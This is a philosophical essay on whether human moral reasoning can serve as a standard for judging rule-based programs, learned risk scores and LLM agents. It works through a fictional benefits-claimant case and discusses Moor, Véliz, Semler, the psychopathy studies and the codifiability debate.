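# Human moral reasoning as a standard for judging learning and decision-making algorithms

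## What is being compared, and what a standard would have to do

Human moral reasoning is the thinking by which people work out what they morally ought to do. Philosophers have always studied it, and psychologists have for about a century. Recently it has also become a practical standard for judging software. Governments, banks and courts now leave some decisions about people partly or wholly to software, and many people ask chatbots for personal advice, so critics and defenders of these systems both ask whether the machine reasons about right and wrong as a person does. Machine ethics, the field that designs and studies machines with ethical abilities, has not settled how to answer that question. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan surveyed the existing tests in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* and found no agreed standard. Test designers had rarely stated which ability they meant to measure.

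### Judgement, reasoning and agency

A moral judgement is a verdict that something is right, wrong, permitted, required, good or bad. Moral reasoning is one way to reach such a verdict. The reasoner finds the morally relevant features of a case (the facts that bear on what ought to happen), weighs them as reasons and reaches a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) emphasizes responsibility. It describes reasoning as active or explicit thinking in which someone, guided responsibly by her assessment of her reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer to a well-defined question.

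The encyclopedia's example is a student who came to Jean-Paul Sartre for advice in occupied Paris. He could stay with his mother, who would otherwise be alone, or leave to join the Free French in England. Sartre doubted that reasoning could settle the matter. But before the student could weigh the options, he had to notice that both his mother and the Free French had a claim on him, and the encyclopedia includes this noticing in moral reasoning. This matters for testing machines because whoever writes a test question has usually done the noticing already and put the relevant features in the description.

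A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does.

A being can have one of these without the next. Someone who sees a man kick a dog judges at once that it is wrong, without weighing anything. (One could say that she reasons tacitly, and in an emergency judging at once may be better.) A bright eight-year-old can weigh a promise to a friend against her sister's distress and reach a sensible conclusion, yet nobody holds her responsible as they would an adult. An adult who never considers what he owes other people is still a moral agent, which is why they blame him for it.

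The word "judgement" can also mislead when applied to machines. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, distinguishes an output that matters morally from a judgement with moral content. A diagnosis or a criminal risk score can change a life without being about right or wrong. Sparks also argues that a machine built to apply one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, would not make moral judgements just by applying it, because it could not ask whether maximising utility is really right. The requirement is to be able to ask this question, so a convinced utilitarian who stopped asking it years ago still qualifies because they could start again.

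### One claimant, three systems

In a fictional case, a woman lives on a benefit that requires her to report her income every month. One month her report arrives nineteen days late, with a letter in which she explains that she has moved into her father's flat to nurse him and that he has a few weeks to live. The benefits office must decide whether to stop her payments.

A thoughtful caseworker would probably want to know why the deadline exists (presumably to avoid paying people who no longer qualify) and whether the claimant's income had changed. He might wonder how hard it would have been for her to telephone, and what losing the money would do to her in the month her father died. He might also consider that other claimants filed on time despite troubles of their own, which might count against her.

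Now suppose the office uses a hand-written rule that stops payments if no report has arrived fourteen days after the deadline. The program subtracts one date from the other and outputs "stop", without receiving any information about her father. An official could add an exception for people caring for a dying relative, and the program would then output "continue" whenever somebody ticked the box for that exception. The official would have done the moral reasoning while drafting it.

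A learned risk score works differently. It comes from a learning system, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from rules that someone wrote by hand. Engineers collect several years of closed cases, each with a recorded outcome, say whether the claimant broke the reporting rules again within a year. A program then finds the weights that best predict that outcome. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the score is

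p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact from the file, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Suppose training produced b = −1.5, a weight of 0.8 for each late report in the past year, and a weight of 0.6 for a recent change of address. The claimant has two late reports, counting this one, and one change of address. So z = −1.5 + 1.6 + 0.6 = 0.7, and p is about 0.67. If the office stops payments at any score above 0.6, it stops her payments.

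Her father's illness is not an input to this calculation either, but it affects the result because she changed her address to nurse him. Without the move, z would be 0.1 and her score about 0.52, under the cut-off. A caseworker would probably count her reason for moving in her favour, but the calculation counts the move against her. At best, the score is a good estimate of how likely she is to miss another deadline, which does not settle whether the office ought to stop her money.

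The last system is a large language model (LLM) that acts through tools. An LLM learns from a great deal of text and generates its answers piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a "harness", a layer of ordinary code that assembles the prompts, calls the tools and returns the results to the model. The harness runs the model through a loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete, without a person directing each step.

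This system can read the whole file, including the letter, and the office's guidance. Its tools might let it search records, write to the claimant, and suspend or continue a payment. On one run it might find that the guidance excuses lateness after a bereavement but does not mention the weeks before one, ask the claimant for a doctor's note, and continue the payments while it waits. On another run it might write a kind paragraph about her father and suspend the payments. Dennis and colleagues point out that the same chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt, and that a developer's updates can change a model's behaviour without changing its name.

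The kind paragraph followed by the suspension also shows that judging and deciding can be separated. Dennis and colleagues describe a user who asks a chatbot to turn a photograph of an ex-partner into pornography. The chatbot makes a moral judgement when it retrieves the information that this is wrong, and a moral decision when it refuses. They observe that most ethical tests for LLMs have looked at the judgements. They also distinguish a machine that decides from one that advises a person who will then decide. Legal rules about automated decisions often depend on this difference.

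### Three jobs for a standard

Suppose the office wants to hold all three systems to the standard of human moral reasoning. It could want quite different things from that standard.

It might want the right answers, in which case human verdicts would serve as an answer key. It would give the same thousand old cases to experienced caseworkers and to the system, then count the matches. This method is inexpensive and easy to repeat, and it assumes that the caseworkers are mostly right, or at least mostly agree.

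A standard might require a system to reach its answer in the right way. Evaluators would then compare its reasoning with how people think, checking whether it picked out the father's illness unprompted, treated it as a reason, and would have answered differently if the excuse had been a holiday. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue that current evaluations of LLMs rely too heavily on the accuracy of verdicts and neglect the quality of the reasoning. But using people as the model of a good process requires knowing how they actually reason, which is itself disputed.

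The comparison might instead be meant to determine whether the system is a moral agent at all. Adult humans are the only undisputed moral agents, so whatever makes them answerable for what they do would be the threshold for moral agency.

A system can do well by one of these measures and badly by another. The rule with the extra tick-box gives the claimant the answer most caseworkers would give, but involves no reasoning. An LLM could find every relevant consideration, weigh them all sensibly, and still decide to stop the payments when most caseworkers would not. We can think a decision is mistaken and still accept that whoever made it reasoned competently. A caseworker who stops the payments because he dislikes the woman's accent has given a bad answer for a bad reason, but he is still a moral agent, since otherwise there would be nobody to blame. So the threshold for moral agency is not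 simply a higher standard of answers or reasoning.

"Human" therefore needs to mean different people for different purposes. Ordinary adults, prejudices included, are good enough to set the threshold, but an answer key has to come from people who judge well, and someone has to decide who those people are.

Even a machine that met all of these standards would not automatically be the right one to decide, as the philosopher James Moor argues in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). A robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she would probably still prefer to choose it herself, with good reason. But he also thinks a machine might have distributed help more fairly than the incompetent human relief effort in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

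### Competence and performance

Much of the debate about LLMs uses the terms "competence" and "performance", which come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky defined competence as a speaker's knowledge of her language and performance as her use of it in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker, who has no memory limits, is never distracted and makes no slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer from it the system of rules that the speaker has mastered.

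Chomsky gave two warnings about this, and both also apply to morality. First, speakers are mostly unaware of the rules they have mastered and may misreport them. Second, a grammar describes what a speaker knows, not the steps she takes to produce a sentence. Similarly, a theory could predict every moral verdict people give without explaining how they reach those verdicts.

John Rawls proposed the analogy between grammar and the moral sense. *Reviving Rawls' linguistic analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) uses it to ask whether there is a universal moral grammar, whether people are aware of its workings, how a child could acquire it from limited experience, and whether some brain damage disrupts moral competence while sparing other kinds of reasoning. A well-known objection, pressed by Thomas Nagel, is that native speakers of English cannot all be wrong about what counts as English,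 but a whole society can condemn something that is not wrong. If Nagel is right, human agreement alone cannot establish that the answers used to judge an algorithm are correct.

The distinction explains why a single bad decision proves little. A caseworker who stops the payments late on a Friday without opening the letter has performed badly, but his colleagues would not conclude that he is incapable of moral reasoning.

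Chomsky's speakers know more than their speech shows, but the usual worry about LLMs is that they might produce faultless answers with little competence behind them. Moral performance now usually means producing morally acceptable answers or actions, by whatever process, and moral competence means the capacity to produce them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas and colleagues, draws a distinction close to this one. *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), instead defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Taken literally, that definition would include much of what others call performance, perhaps even the rule with the tick-box.

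### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Many writers on machine ethics still use Moor's classification of ethical agents. Ethical impact agents are agents whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a computerised watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into their design, such as a cash machine that pays out the correct sum and caps daily withdrawals. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out what to do when principles conflict. Full ethical agents can do this too, and have intentionality (thoughts that are about things), consciousness and free will. Normal adult humans are the prime examples. A machine may be of several kinds at once, and the difference between implicit and explicit agents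 may be only a matter of degree.

The benefits office's risk score and the rule without the tick-box are both ethical impact agents. Adding the tick-box makes the rule a modest implicit ethical agent. The caseworker is a full ethical agent.

The LLM is harder to place. Moor considered explicit ethical robots futuristic in 2007, and he described them in two ways that do not quite match. He wrote that they act from ethics and not merely in accordance with it, but in his summary he required only that such an agent have general principles or "at least act as if it had" them. The LLM meets the "as if" version on runs where it finds the gap in the guidance and holds off the suspension. People disagree about whether it acts from ethics. Moor proposed asking the machine for its justifications and checking whether they were as good as those of good human decision-makers.

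Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that the weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. The disagreement is partly about words, since Moor's term is much broader than "moral agent" and covers things, such as a watch, that nobody proposes to blame. But it also matters in practice, because if the software is not an agent, someone else stopped the claimant's payments, and she may want to know who.

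### Five views

Philosophers and AI researchers give five main answers to the question of what in human moral reasoning a machine would have to share, if anything:

- Moral agency depends on feeling, so a being for which nothing feels good or bad cannot be a moral agent, however well it answers.
- Nobody can reduce morality to rules that apply without further judgement, so good moral judgement takes a sensitivity to particular cases that rule-following cannot replace.
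- Moral agents are beings that act for reasons and answer to others for what they do, and a machine that cannot do both is not one of them.
- Moral competence is a set of functions, such as detecting morally relevant features and responding to them, and any system that carries them out has it, whatever its material.
- People reason about morality too badly, and differ too much from one another, for their reasoning to be the standard for anything else.

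## The view that moral agency depends on feeling

A caseworker who reads the claimant's letter may feel sorry for her, but nobody has good evidence that the rule, the risk score or the LLM feels anything. Many people think this alone shows that a machine cannot be a moral agent. In *Moral zombies*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) gives the fullest recent argument for that conclusion. She argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they lack sentience, the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. Sentience is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, which also includes experiences that feel neither good nor bad, such as seeing a square.

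### Moral zombies

In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human molecule for molecule and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Philosophers use zombies to argue about whether the universe is entirely physical. Véliz asks what a zombie's moral life would be like. Her moral zombie may give to charity and protect vulnerable people, or insult and betray them, but it never feels guilt, empathy or pleasure.

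She grants that we can imagine such a creature doing good and harm, but a hurricane also does harm, and nobody thinks it is an agent. She asks whether we can coherently imagine the zombie as a moral agent. She regards algorithms as something like real moral zombies, since they help decide who gets a job, who loses one and who goes to jail, apparently without feeling anything.

Véliz begins by claiming that a being needs some feel for what brings pleasure and satisfaction to have a conception of what is good. Someone considering an action imagines its results, and flinches at the thought of injuring a stranger or smiles at the thought of pleasing a friend. Véliz calls this an internal moral lab. A machine that feels nothing could have "values" only as items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

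She then argues that a being without values cannot act for moral reasons, because a moral reason is something that matters to the one who acts on it. Her example is a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. The offer accords with ethics, but the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot. It is following an instruction, without wanting to help or knowing what aching arms feel like.

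Véliz argues that without moral reasons an agent lacks the kind of autonomy that matters for morality. She sets aside most of the eight meanings of "autonomy" that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished. Managing without other people's help, for instance, cannot be the relevant kind, because tornadoes do that too. Morality requires self-governance, which means choosing and acting on one's own values, together with responsiveness to reasons. She describes algorithms that find customers for expensive, low-quality colleges by looking for people in poor postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Such an algorithm can neither ask itself whether this is wrong nor resign.

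Véliz argues that an algorithm also cannot be accountable. An accountable being can recognise other people's claims on it and answer to them when it ignores those claims. Following Arpaly, Véliz holds that people deserve praise when they do the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and blame when they ignore those reasons or act from ill will. An algorithm can do none of this. Locking it up would not punish it, since it does not value its freedom. Véliz concludes that the people who design, buy and supervise algorithms are responsible for the harm algorithms cause, and she worries that calling an algorithm a moral agent would let these people avoid that responsibility.

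Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it one way or another, has become dated. The LLM at the benefits office might well change its decision after reading the claimant's letter, and chatbots sometimes refuse to do what their users ask, which at least looks like responding to reasons. But Véliz had already considered this appearance, because a complete moral zombie would look responsive too. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and it moves. If it has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it has responded to the reason she gave. So the argument can still hold as software improves, provided that feeling is what turns a fact into a reason.

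Véliz supports this with two claims that are easy to confuse, though someone could accept either and reject the other. The first is that a being that has never felt pain does not understand what it is doing when it hurts someone. The second is that a being without feelings might know all about pain and still have nothing to make it care.

### Consciousness and blame

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, Himma gives two requirements for a machine to be a moral agent. It must be able to choose its acts freely, and it must know right from wrong, which includes understanding moral concepts and basic principles, recognizing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying the principle correctly in clear cases.

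Himma acknowledges that neither requirement mentions consciousness, but he thinks both presuppose it. He also argues that holding a being accountable, through praise, blame, reward or punishment, makes sense only if it can have conscious states such as pride and shame. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, treat Himma's account as the standard view, although they think future systems might achieve a limited moral agency without consciousness.

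The argument from accountability works better for punishment than for blame. Blaming someone is partly a way of making them feel bad, but it is also a demand that they explain themselves, make amends and act differently next time. People make this demand of companies, which have no feelings of their own. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes the possible reply that companies consist of conscious people, and does not rely on the example. She argues instead that some kinds of praise would be out of place for an agent that could not enjoy them, but that such an agent could still deserve praise for acting on the right reason.

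### Hume and the sentimentalists

Véliz describes her position as Humean. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. On this view, a walker who believes that a stranger is drowning will go into the water only if she also has some concern for him, or some other passion. Hume also gave emotion a central place in moral judgement, as Shaftesbury and Hutcheson had before him. Philosophers who do so are called sentimentalists.

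They disagree about what that place is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a dispute between two of them. Allan Gibbard holds that an act is wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent that person. Shaun Nichols objects that this is too intellectual, because children distinguish hitting from breaches of etiquette by the age of four but do not understand guilt until about seven. Nichols thinks that children learn rules mainly from the people around them, and that some rules gain special standing because breaking them arouses strong feelings.

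He tested this with disgust. In one of his stories, a dinner guest called Bill spits in his water glass before drinking from it. If strong feeling gives a rule its special standing, people should treat Bill's behaviour more like hitting than like wearing pyjamas to school, even though he seems to harm nobody. They did, and many thought it would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it. But when Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the experiment and asked whether Bill had negatively affected anyone, 71% said he had affected the other guests. Those who saw harm were also more likely to say that the hosts' permission made no difference. In a second experiment, these researchers measured people's sensitivity to disgust two weeks before asking about the stories, and it did not correlate with their answers. People's answers may have depended on whether they believed someone was harmed.

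Véliz's conclusion does not follow even if sentimentalists are right about people. They may have described only how humans reach moral judgements, and other beings could reach them differently. On Gibbard's account, someone making a moral judgement has to work out when guilt would be rational, but it is not obvious that she must ever have felt guilty herself.

### Evidence from psychopathy

Psychopaths seem to offer a natural experiment on this view, because they typically have normal intelligence and know the prevailing rules but show little guilt, remorse or sympathy. If moral understanding depends on feeling, they should understand morality less well than other people.

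The usual test of whether people distinguish moral from conventional transgressions is one that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children in the 1970s. The experimenter describes a transgression, such as pushing another child off a swing or wearing pyjamas to school, and asks whether it is wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, whether it would be wrong in another school or country, and why. The judgement counts as moral if the child thinks the act would be wrong whatever the authorities said, and in other places too, and as conventional if permission or a change of place would make the act acceptable. Most children can tell the standard examples apart by age four, and they usually explain the moral ones by mentioning harm.

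In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic prisoners, all of whom faced charges of murder or manslaughter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the non-psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do, while the psychopaths responded to both kinds of transgression alike. Neil Levy drew on this result to argue that psychopaths regard hurting someone as no more wrong than double-parking, and that there are grounds for excusing them from moral responsibility altogether. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett also drew on it, and concluded that psychopathic offenders are not moral agents.

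However, Blair's psychopaths erred in the opposite direction from the one Levy's comparison suggests. As *Psychopaths and blame* explains, they tended to say that no transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it, so they treated wearing pyjamas like hitting. They may have been unable to tell the difference, but prisoners who wanted to seem reformed would also have had reason to condemn everything.

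In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. Participants had to classify each transgression as either moral or conventional, so that condemning everything was no longer a useful strategy. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

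This study deserves more weight than Blair's because it was larger and its format made strategic answers harder. It is not decisive, because a total psychopathy score combines emotional coldness with impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour and so could hide an effect of coldness alone. The test may also measure something other than moral understanding. The philosopher David Shoemaker cites a study in which ordinary children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional transgressions once the researchers matched the examples for seriousness.

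Other tests have not settled the matter. Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies of psychopaths that used Turiel's test and five other methods, and concluded that any deficits in moral judgement seem subtle. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* defends the role of feeling by arguing that the usual moral dilemmas test abstract principles rather than judgements about distressing someone. When the researchers asked separately about causing emotional distress and causing physical harm, they found an effect of psychopathy.

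If Blair was right that people with weak moral emotions have a poorer grasp of what makes a moral wrong distinctive, that would suggest that feeling contributes to human moral understanding. We lose that evidence if Aharoni and colleagues were right that people can recognise moral wrongs without much guilt or sympathy. Neither result applies to a being that feels nothing at all, because psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain.

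Véliz claims that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient, and she suggests that moral emotions may be necessary too. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. But this is a correlation among people who all feel something, so it does little to show what would happen without any feeling.

I think psychopaths are a bigger problem for Véliz's claim about knowledge than for her claim about caring. They know what pain is like but are not much troubled by other people's. If they are not full moral agents, as Véliz believes, then having felt pain is not enough to make someone a full moral agent. This fits the results of Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), who found in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* that psychopathic traits were associated with a difference in what people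 would choose but not in what they judged acceptable.

### Semler's reply

Semler imagines a team that wants to build a robot with moral agency and can give it any capacity except phenomenal consciousness. She examines four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that the robot could have all of them. Because sentience is a kind of phenomenal consciousness, her argument would also show that moral agency doesn't require sentience.

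To act intentionally, the robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, yet it can lead someone to pack her passport. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard doesn't need to come with a feeling either. Some theories define desire by the pleasure of satisfying it, but Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the two must be distinct. An intention is largely a matter of having a plan.

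**Moral concepts.** Semler holds that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and flexibly. The concepts of equality and democracy do not seem to require any particular feeling. Pain is a harder case, but we also have a third-person concept of it for thinking about other people's pain. A robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing pain is bad. Semler thinks this would be enough for the robot to know its obligations.

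Semler is answering the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, who compares the concept of wrongness to the concept of red. A blind person with a device that detects light frequencies could say which things are red, but would miss the connections between colours and moods. Rodogno thinks a being without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means. Semler replies that it is too strict to say the blind person lacks the concept of red, and that a blind person could learn how colours affect people.

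Suppose Aleks could get home faster by a route on which he would injure a bystander. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the injury, count it as a reason against that route, and be able to change his decision if the facts change. Semler argues that he could do all this without feeling anything. He might learn about the injury from a description, for example. Véliz says that an agent must feel the pull of a reason to respond to it, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also suggest that moral judgement may need a felt quality. Semler thinks this confuses how people usually decide with how any agent must decide. People sometimes decide well by resisting what they feel, especially when they are frightened or their own interests are at stake.

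**Moral understanding.** Semler borrows a list of reasoning abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, explain it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. Semler also distinguishes representing what another person feels from sharing the feeling, and argues that representing it is enough for moral understanding, because people already understand the importance of experiences they have never had. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and we can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without knowing what its pain is like.

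Semler accepts that feelings often motivate people to act well, but she denies that only feelings can. She argues that the opposite view comes close to saying that people do right only to feel good or avoid feeling bad, which most philosophers reject. The robot could desire that other people do well, where a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. It might even be less selfish than we are, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying its own desires.

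The comparison with selfishness is the weakest part of Véliz's case. A father who hears his child scream feels alarm and runs to help, but not to relieve his alarm. His concern can require feeling and still be about the child. So Véliz can hold that caring has to be felt without holding that everyone acts for the sake of their own feelings.

### Does knowing that pain is bad require having felt it?

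Semler admits that her argument is partly speculative, because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She also says her opponents have to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt some pain would help with morality more generally.

Véliz's best reply is that everyone in Semler's examples has felt something. The person who has never been a refugee, for instance, has been frightened and homesick. Véliz requires only that people have some experience of pleasure and pain, not the same experience as the person they might harm. Someone who has never given birth can therefore sympathise with a woman in labour.

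Semler doubts that this small stock of experience is enough to understand other people's suffering. Ordinary sadness does not teach anyone what depression is like, and a depressed person might reasonably object to being told that it does. But a person might still learn from sadness that there are states people badly want to be out of, which is a start on understanding depression and most other kinds of suffering. A machine that has felt nothing has no such start. It could report that people in pain want the pain to stop because it feels bad, but it would have to rely on what people say about how pain feels.

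Someone may be morally responsible for a harm without being able to feel what it is like. For example, a landlord born without a sense of smell knows that his cellar stinks because every visitor tells him so. He can air it, warn people about it and charge less for it. If he lets the cellar to a family and doesn't mention the stench, they will rightly blame him, even though he doesn't know what it smells like.

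The landlord has had other unpleasant experiences, so he is not a perfect stand-in for the machine. Still, he shows that a person can know from what others say that something is bad, and be accountable for acting on that knowledge. I think Semler is right that someone can know pain is bad without having felt it. Fully understanding what is bad about pain probably does require having felt it, but Véliz has not shown that a moral agent needs that understanding.

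Véliz's claim about caring is harder to dismiss. Semler's robot has a state that makes it help people, which Semler calls a desire for their good. Véliz would say that nothing matters to the robot, so its goals are not really its own. They disagree about whether a state that functions exactly as caring does is caring, and neither has an argument that the other would have to accept.

### The claimant's case

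On Véliz's view, an LLM that decides the benefits case does not care about the claimant's situation. It might write that it was sorry to hear about her father, but it would not feel sorry, and it could not feel ashamed if it wrongly stopped her payments. She should therefore complain to the officials who chose the system and were supposed to supervise it.

None of this shows that the LLM would make the worse decision. The caseworker who never opened her letter does not feel anything for her either. On Véliz's view, he is still a moral agent because he is capable of caring, and the LLM would not be one even if it read the letter and continued the payments.

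The view is also hard to use as a test, because nobody can observe sentience directly. Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, just as she cannot prove it about rocks. She thinks the burden of proof is on those who say that algorithms feel, and suggests that feeling may require a biological body, with a heart that beats faster and skin that sweats.

We attribute feelings to other people partly because they resemble us in body and behaviour. An LLM's behaviour is poor evidence of feeling. Its training text includes people's accounts of grief, so it could probably describe grief well whether or not it felt any. A moral zombie, by definition, behaves just as a feeling person would. The benefits office could compare two systems on a thousand old cases, question them about their reasons and watch what they did next, and still not know whether either felt anything.

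## The view that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules

Some philosophers doubt that machines can make moral judgements. They argue that a machine can only follow rules, and that morality is not codifiable, meaning that nobody could state it in rules that apply without further moral judgement. The benefits office's fourteen-day limit can be applied without judgement, but anyone told to treat claimants fairly has to work out what is fair.

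### Aristotle, McDowell and Dancy

Aristotle held that general statements about how to act are true only for the most part. To act well, a person needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. He thought it came from experience, which is why a young person can be good at geometry but not yet wise. He applied the same idea to law, which has to be written in general terms and so sometimes gives the wrong result. A good judge then decides as the lawmaker would have done had he been there. Aristotle compared this to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

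John McDowell revived the idea in his 1979 paper "Virtue and Reason". He argued that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". One objection is that if a kind person isn't following a code, it is unclear what makes her more consistent than someone who does whatever she feels like that day.

McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who is taught to add two correctly continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher objects, he insists that he is going on in the same way. The teacher could give him a rule for interpreting the first rule, but he could misread that too. Most people continue the series alike because they share a training and a sense of what counts as doing the same thing, and no further rule guarantees their agreement.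 McDowell concludes that if even arithmetic depends on this shared training and sense, kindness can be fully rational without following a formula.

This is a good defence of the kind person. It does less to distinguish people from machines, because a pocket calculator also has no rule that interprets itself, yet it adds two correctly.

Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature that is a reason for an act in one case can be a reason against an act in another. Suppose Nadia is deciding whether to tell a story at her colleague Owen's leaving party. The guests would enjoy it, which is normally a reason to tell a story. But this story is about the day Owen wet himself during a presentation, and the guests would enjoy watching him squirm, so their enjoyment is a reason not to tell it.

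On Dancy's view, telling the story would be unkind even if no guests laughed, and their enjoyment would make it worse. Someone who thinks enjoyment always counts in favour would instead say that the guests' fun is a reason to tell the story, but that Owen's humiliation outweighs it. The case for telling it would then get stronger as more people laughed, and at a big enough party Nadia ought to tell it. Dancy thinks any feature of a situation might count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another, and that moral judgement therefore does not depend on general principles. Philosophers call this position particularism.

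A defender of principles can say that Nadia has misdescribed the reason, and that innocent enjoyment always counts in favour. But "innocent" is a moral word, and applying it takes judgement. The defender could try "enjoyment of anything except another person's distress", but that would exclude an audience's enjoyment of seeing the villain of a play get caught. It would also need a clause for people like Owen's brother, who loves being teased. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have pointed out that reversals alone do not rule out a code, because a code could list the conditions under which each feature counts for or against an act. To rule one out, Dancy must also claim that the list never ends, or that nobody can finish it without using words like "cruel". Nobody has proved that claim or produced a finished list.

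### From uncodifiable morality to machines

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used these ideas to argue against autonomous weapons, seeking an objection that better engineering could never answer. John Danaher's *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) sets out their argument in two premises. The first is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement were codifiable, because programmers build machines out of step-by-step instructions. The second is that moral judgement is not codifiable. They conclude that no machine can exercise it.

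Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgement requires instead of rules. It might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the capacity to adjust principles and intuitions about cases until they fit together. They think a programmed robot could have none of these.

The view that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules has support even from philosophers who believe in principles. Mill, a utilitarian, accepted that nobody could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. Others say that people need moral judgement to apply any principle. For example, someone who follows the rule "Keep your promises" must still judge whether "I'll try to be there" was a promise.

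Purves and colleagues rely for their premise about machines on Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising artificial intelligence in the 1960s. Researchers at the time mostly tried to write down what people know as facts and rules that a computer could process. Dreyfus replied that much of what people know is skill. An experienced driver sees that the van ahead is about to pull out, rather than working it out by applying a beginner's rules more quickly. Rules of thumb also hold only when other things are equal, so a program needs more rules for determining when they are, and then rules for applying those. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing give them a sense of what matters.

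He was largely right about the programs he was criticising. The benefits office's tick-box has the same problem on a small scale, because it handles only the exceptions that somebody thought of.

Even a sound argument from uncodifiability would not settle whether a soldier or a machine should make the decisions. Purves and colleagues allow that a machine might make fewer factual mistakes than a soldier and act on its decisions more reliably. Danaher imagines a soldier who understands morality but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine without any understanding that does so 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues use a separate argument, about acting for the right reasons, to explain why the soldier might still be preferable.

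### Does a learning system follow a code?

Danaher's main objection in Philosophical Disquisitions is that Purves and colleagues overlook machine learning. A programmer can give a machine rules for finding patterns in sample cases and leave it to form its own moral principles. This objection has become much stronger since 2015. No engineer wrote a rule that nursing a dying father excuses a late report, yet on some runs the office's LLM treats the illness described in the letter as an excuse.

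A program can run on rules even if nobody can state morality as rules. The LLM follows rules when it multiplies and adds billions of numbers in a fixed order, but those rules are about numbers, not fathers or deadlines. Likewise, the caseworker's brain cells obey the laws of chemistry, but nobody concludes that his kindness consists in applying chemistry.

A defender of the argument could add that the network's weights are fixed once training ends, so the whole network amounts to one extremely long rule for turning a text into an answer. If it answered moral questions well, its weights might seem to be the code that McDowell said nobody could write.

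The argument that an LLM cannot make moral judgements because morality cannot be codified fails as it stands, because it uses "code" in two senses. Its claim about morality relies on a narrow sense, in which a code is something a person could state and follow. McDowell and Dancy argued only that good judgement goes beyond the principles people can write down, not that it goes beyond every finite procedure. An LLM does not follow a code in this narrow sense, because a person could not state and follow a list of billions of weights. It does follow one if any finite procedure counts as a code, but the human brain might be a finite procedure too, and then the argument would imply that people cannot make moral judgements.

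Learning systems can also handle reversals of the kind Dancy describes. The office's risk score cannot, because it adds 0.6 for a change of address regardless of who moved or why. But engineers could add a term that applies only to people who moved to nurse a relative. If its weight were −0.9, the claimant's total would fall from 0.7 to −0.2 and her score from about 0.67 to 0.45, which is under the cut-off. Large networks learn many such interactions without anyone specifying them. Fitting the model to real files might produce a positive weight for the new term, though, since a woman whose father is dying may well miss another deadline.

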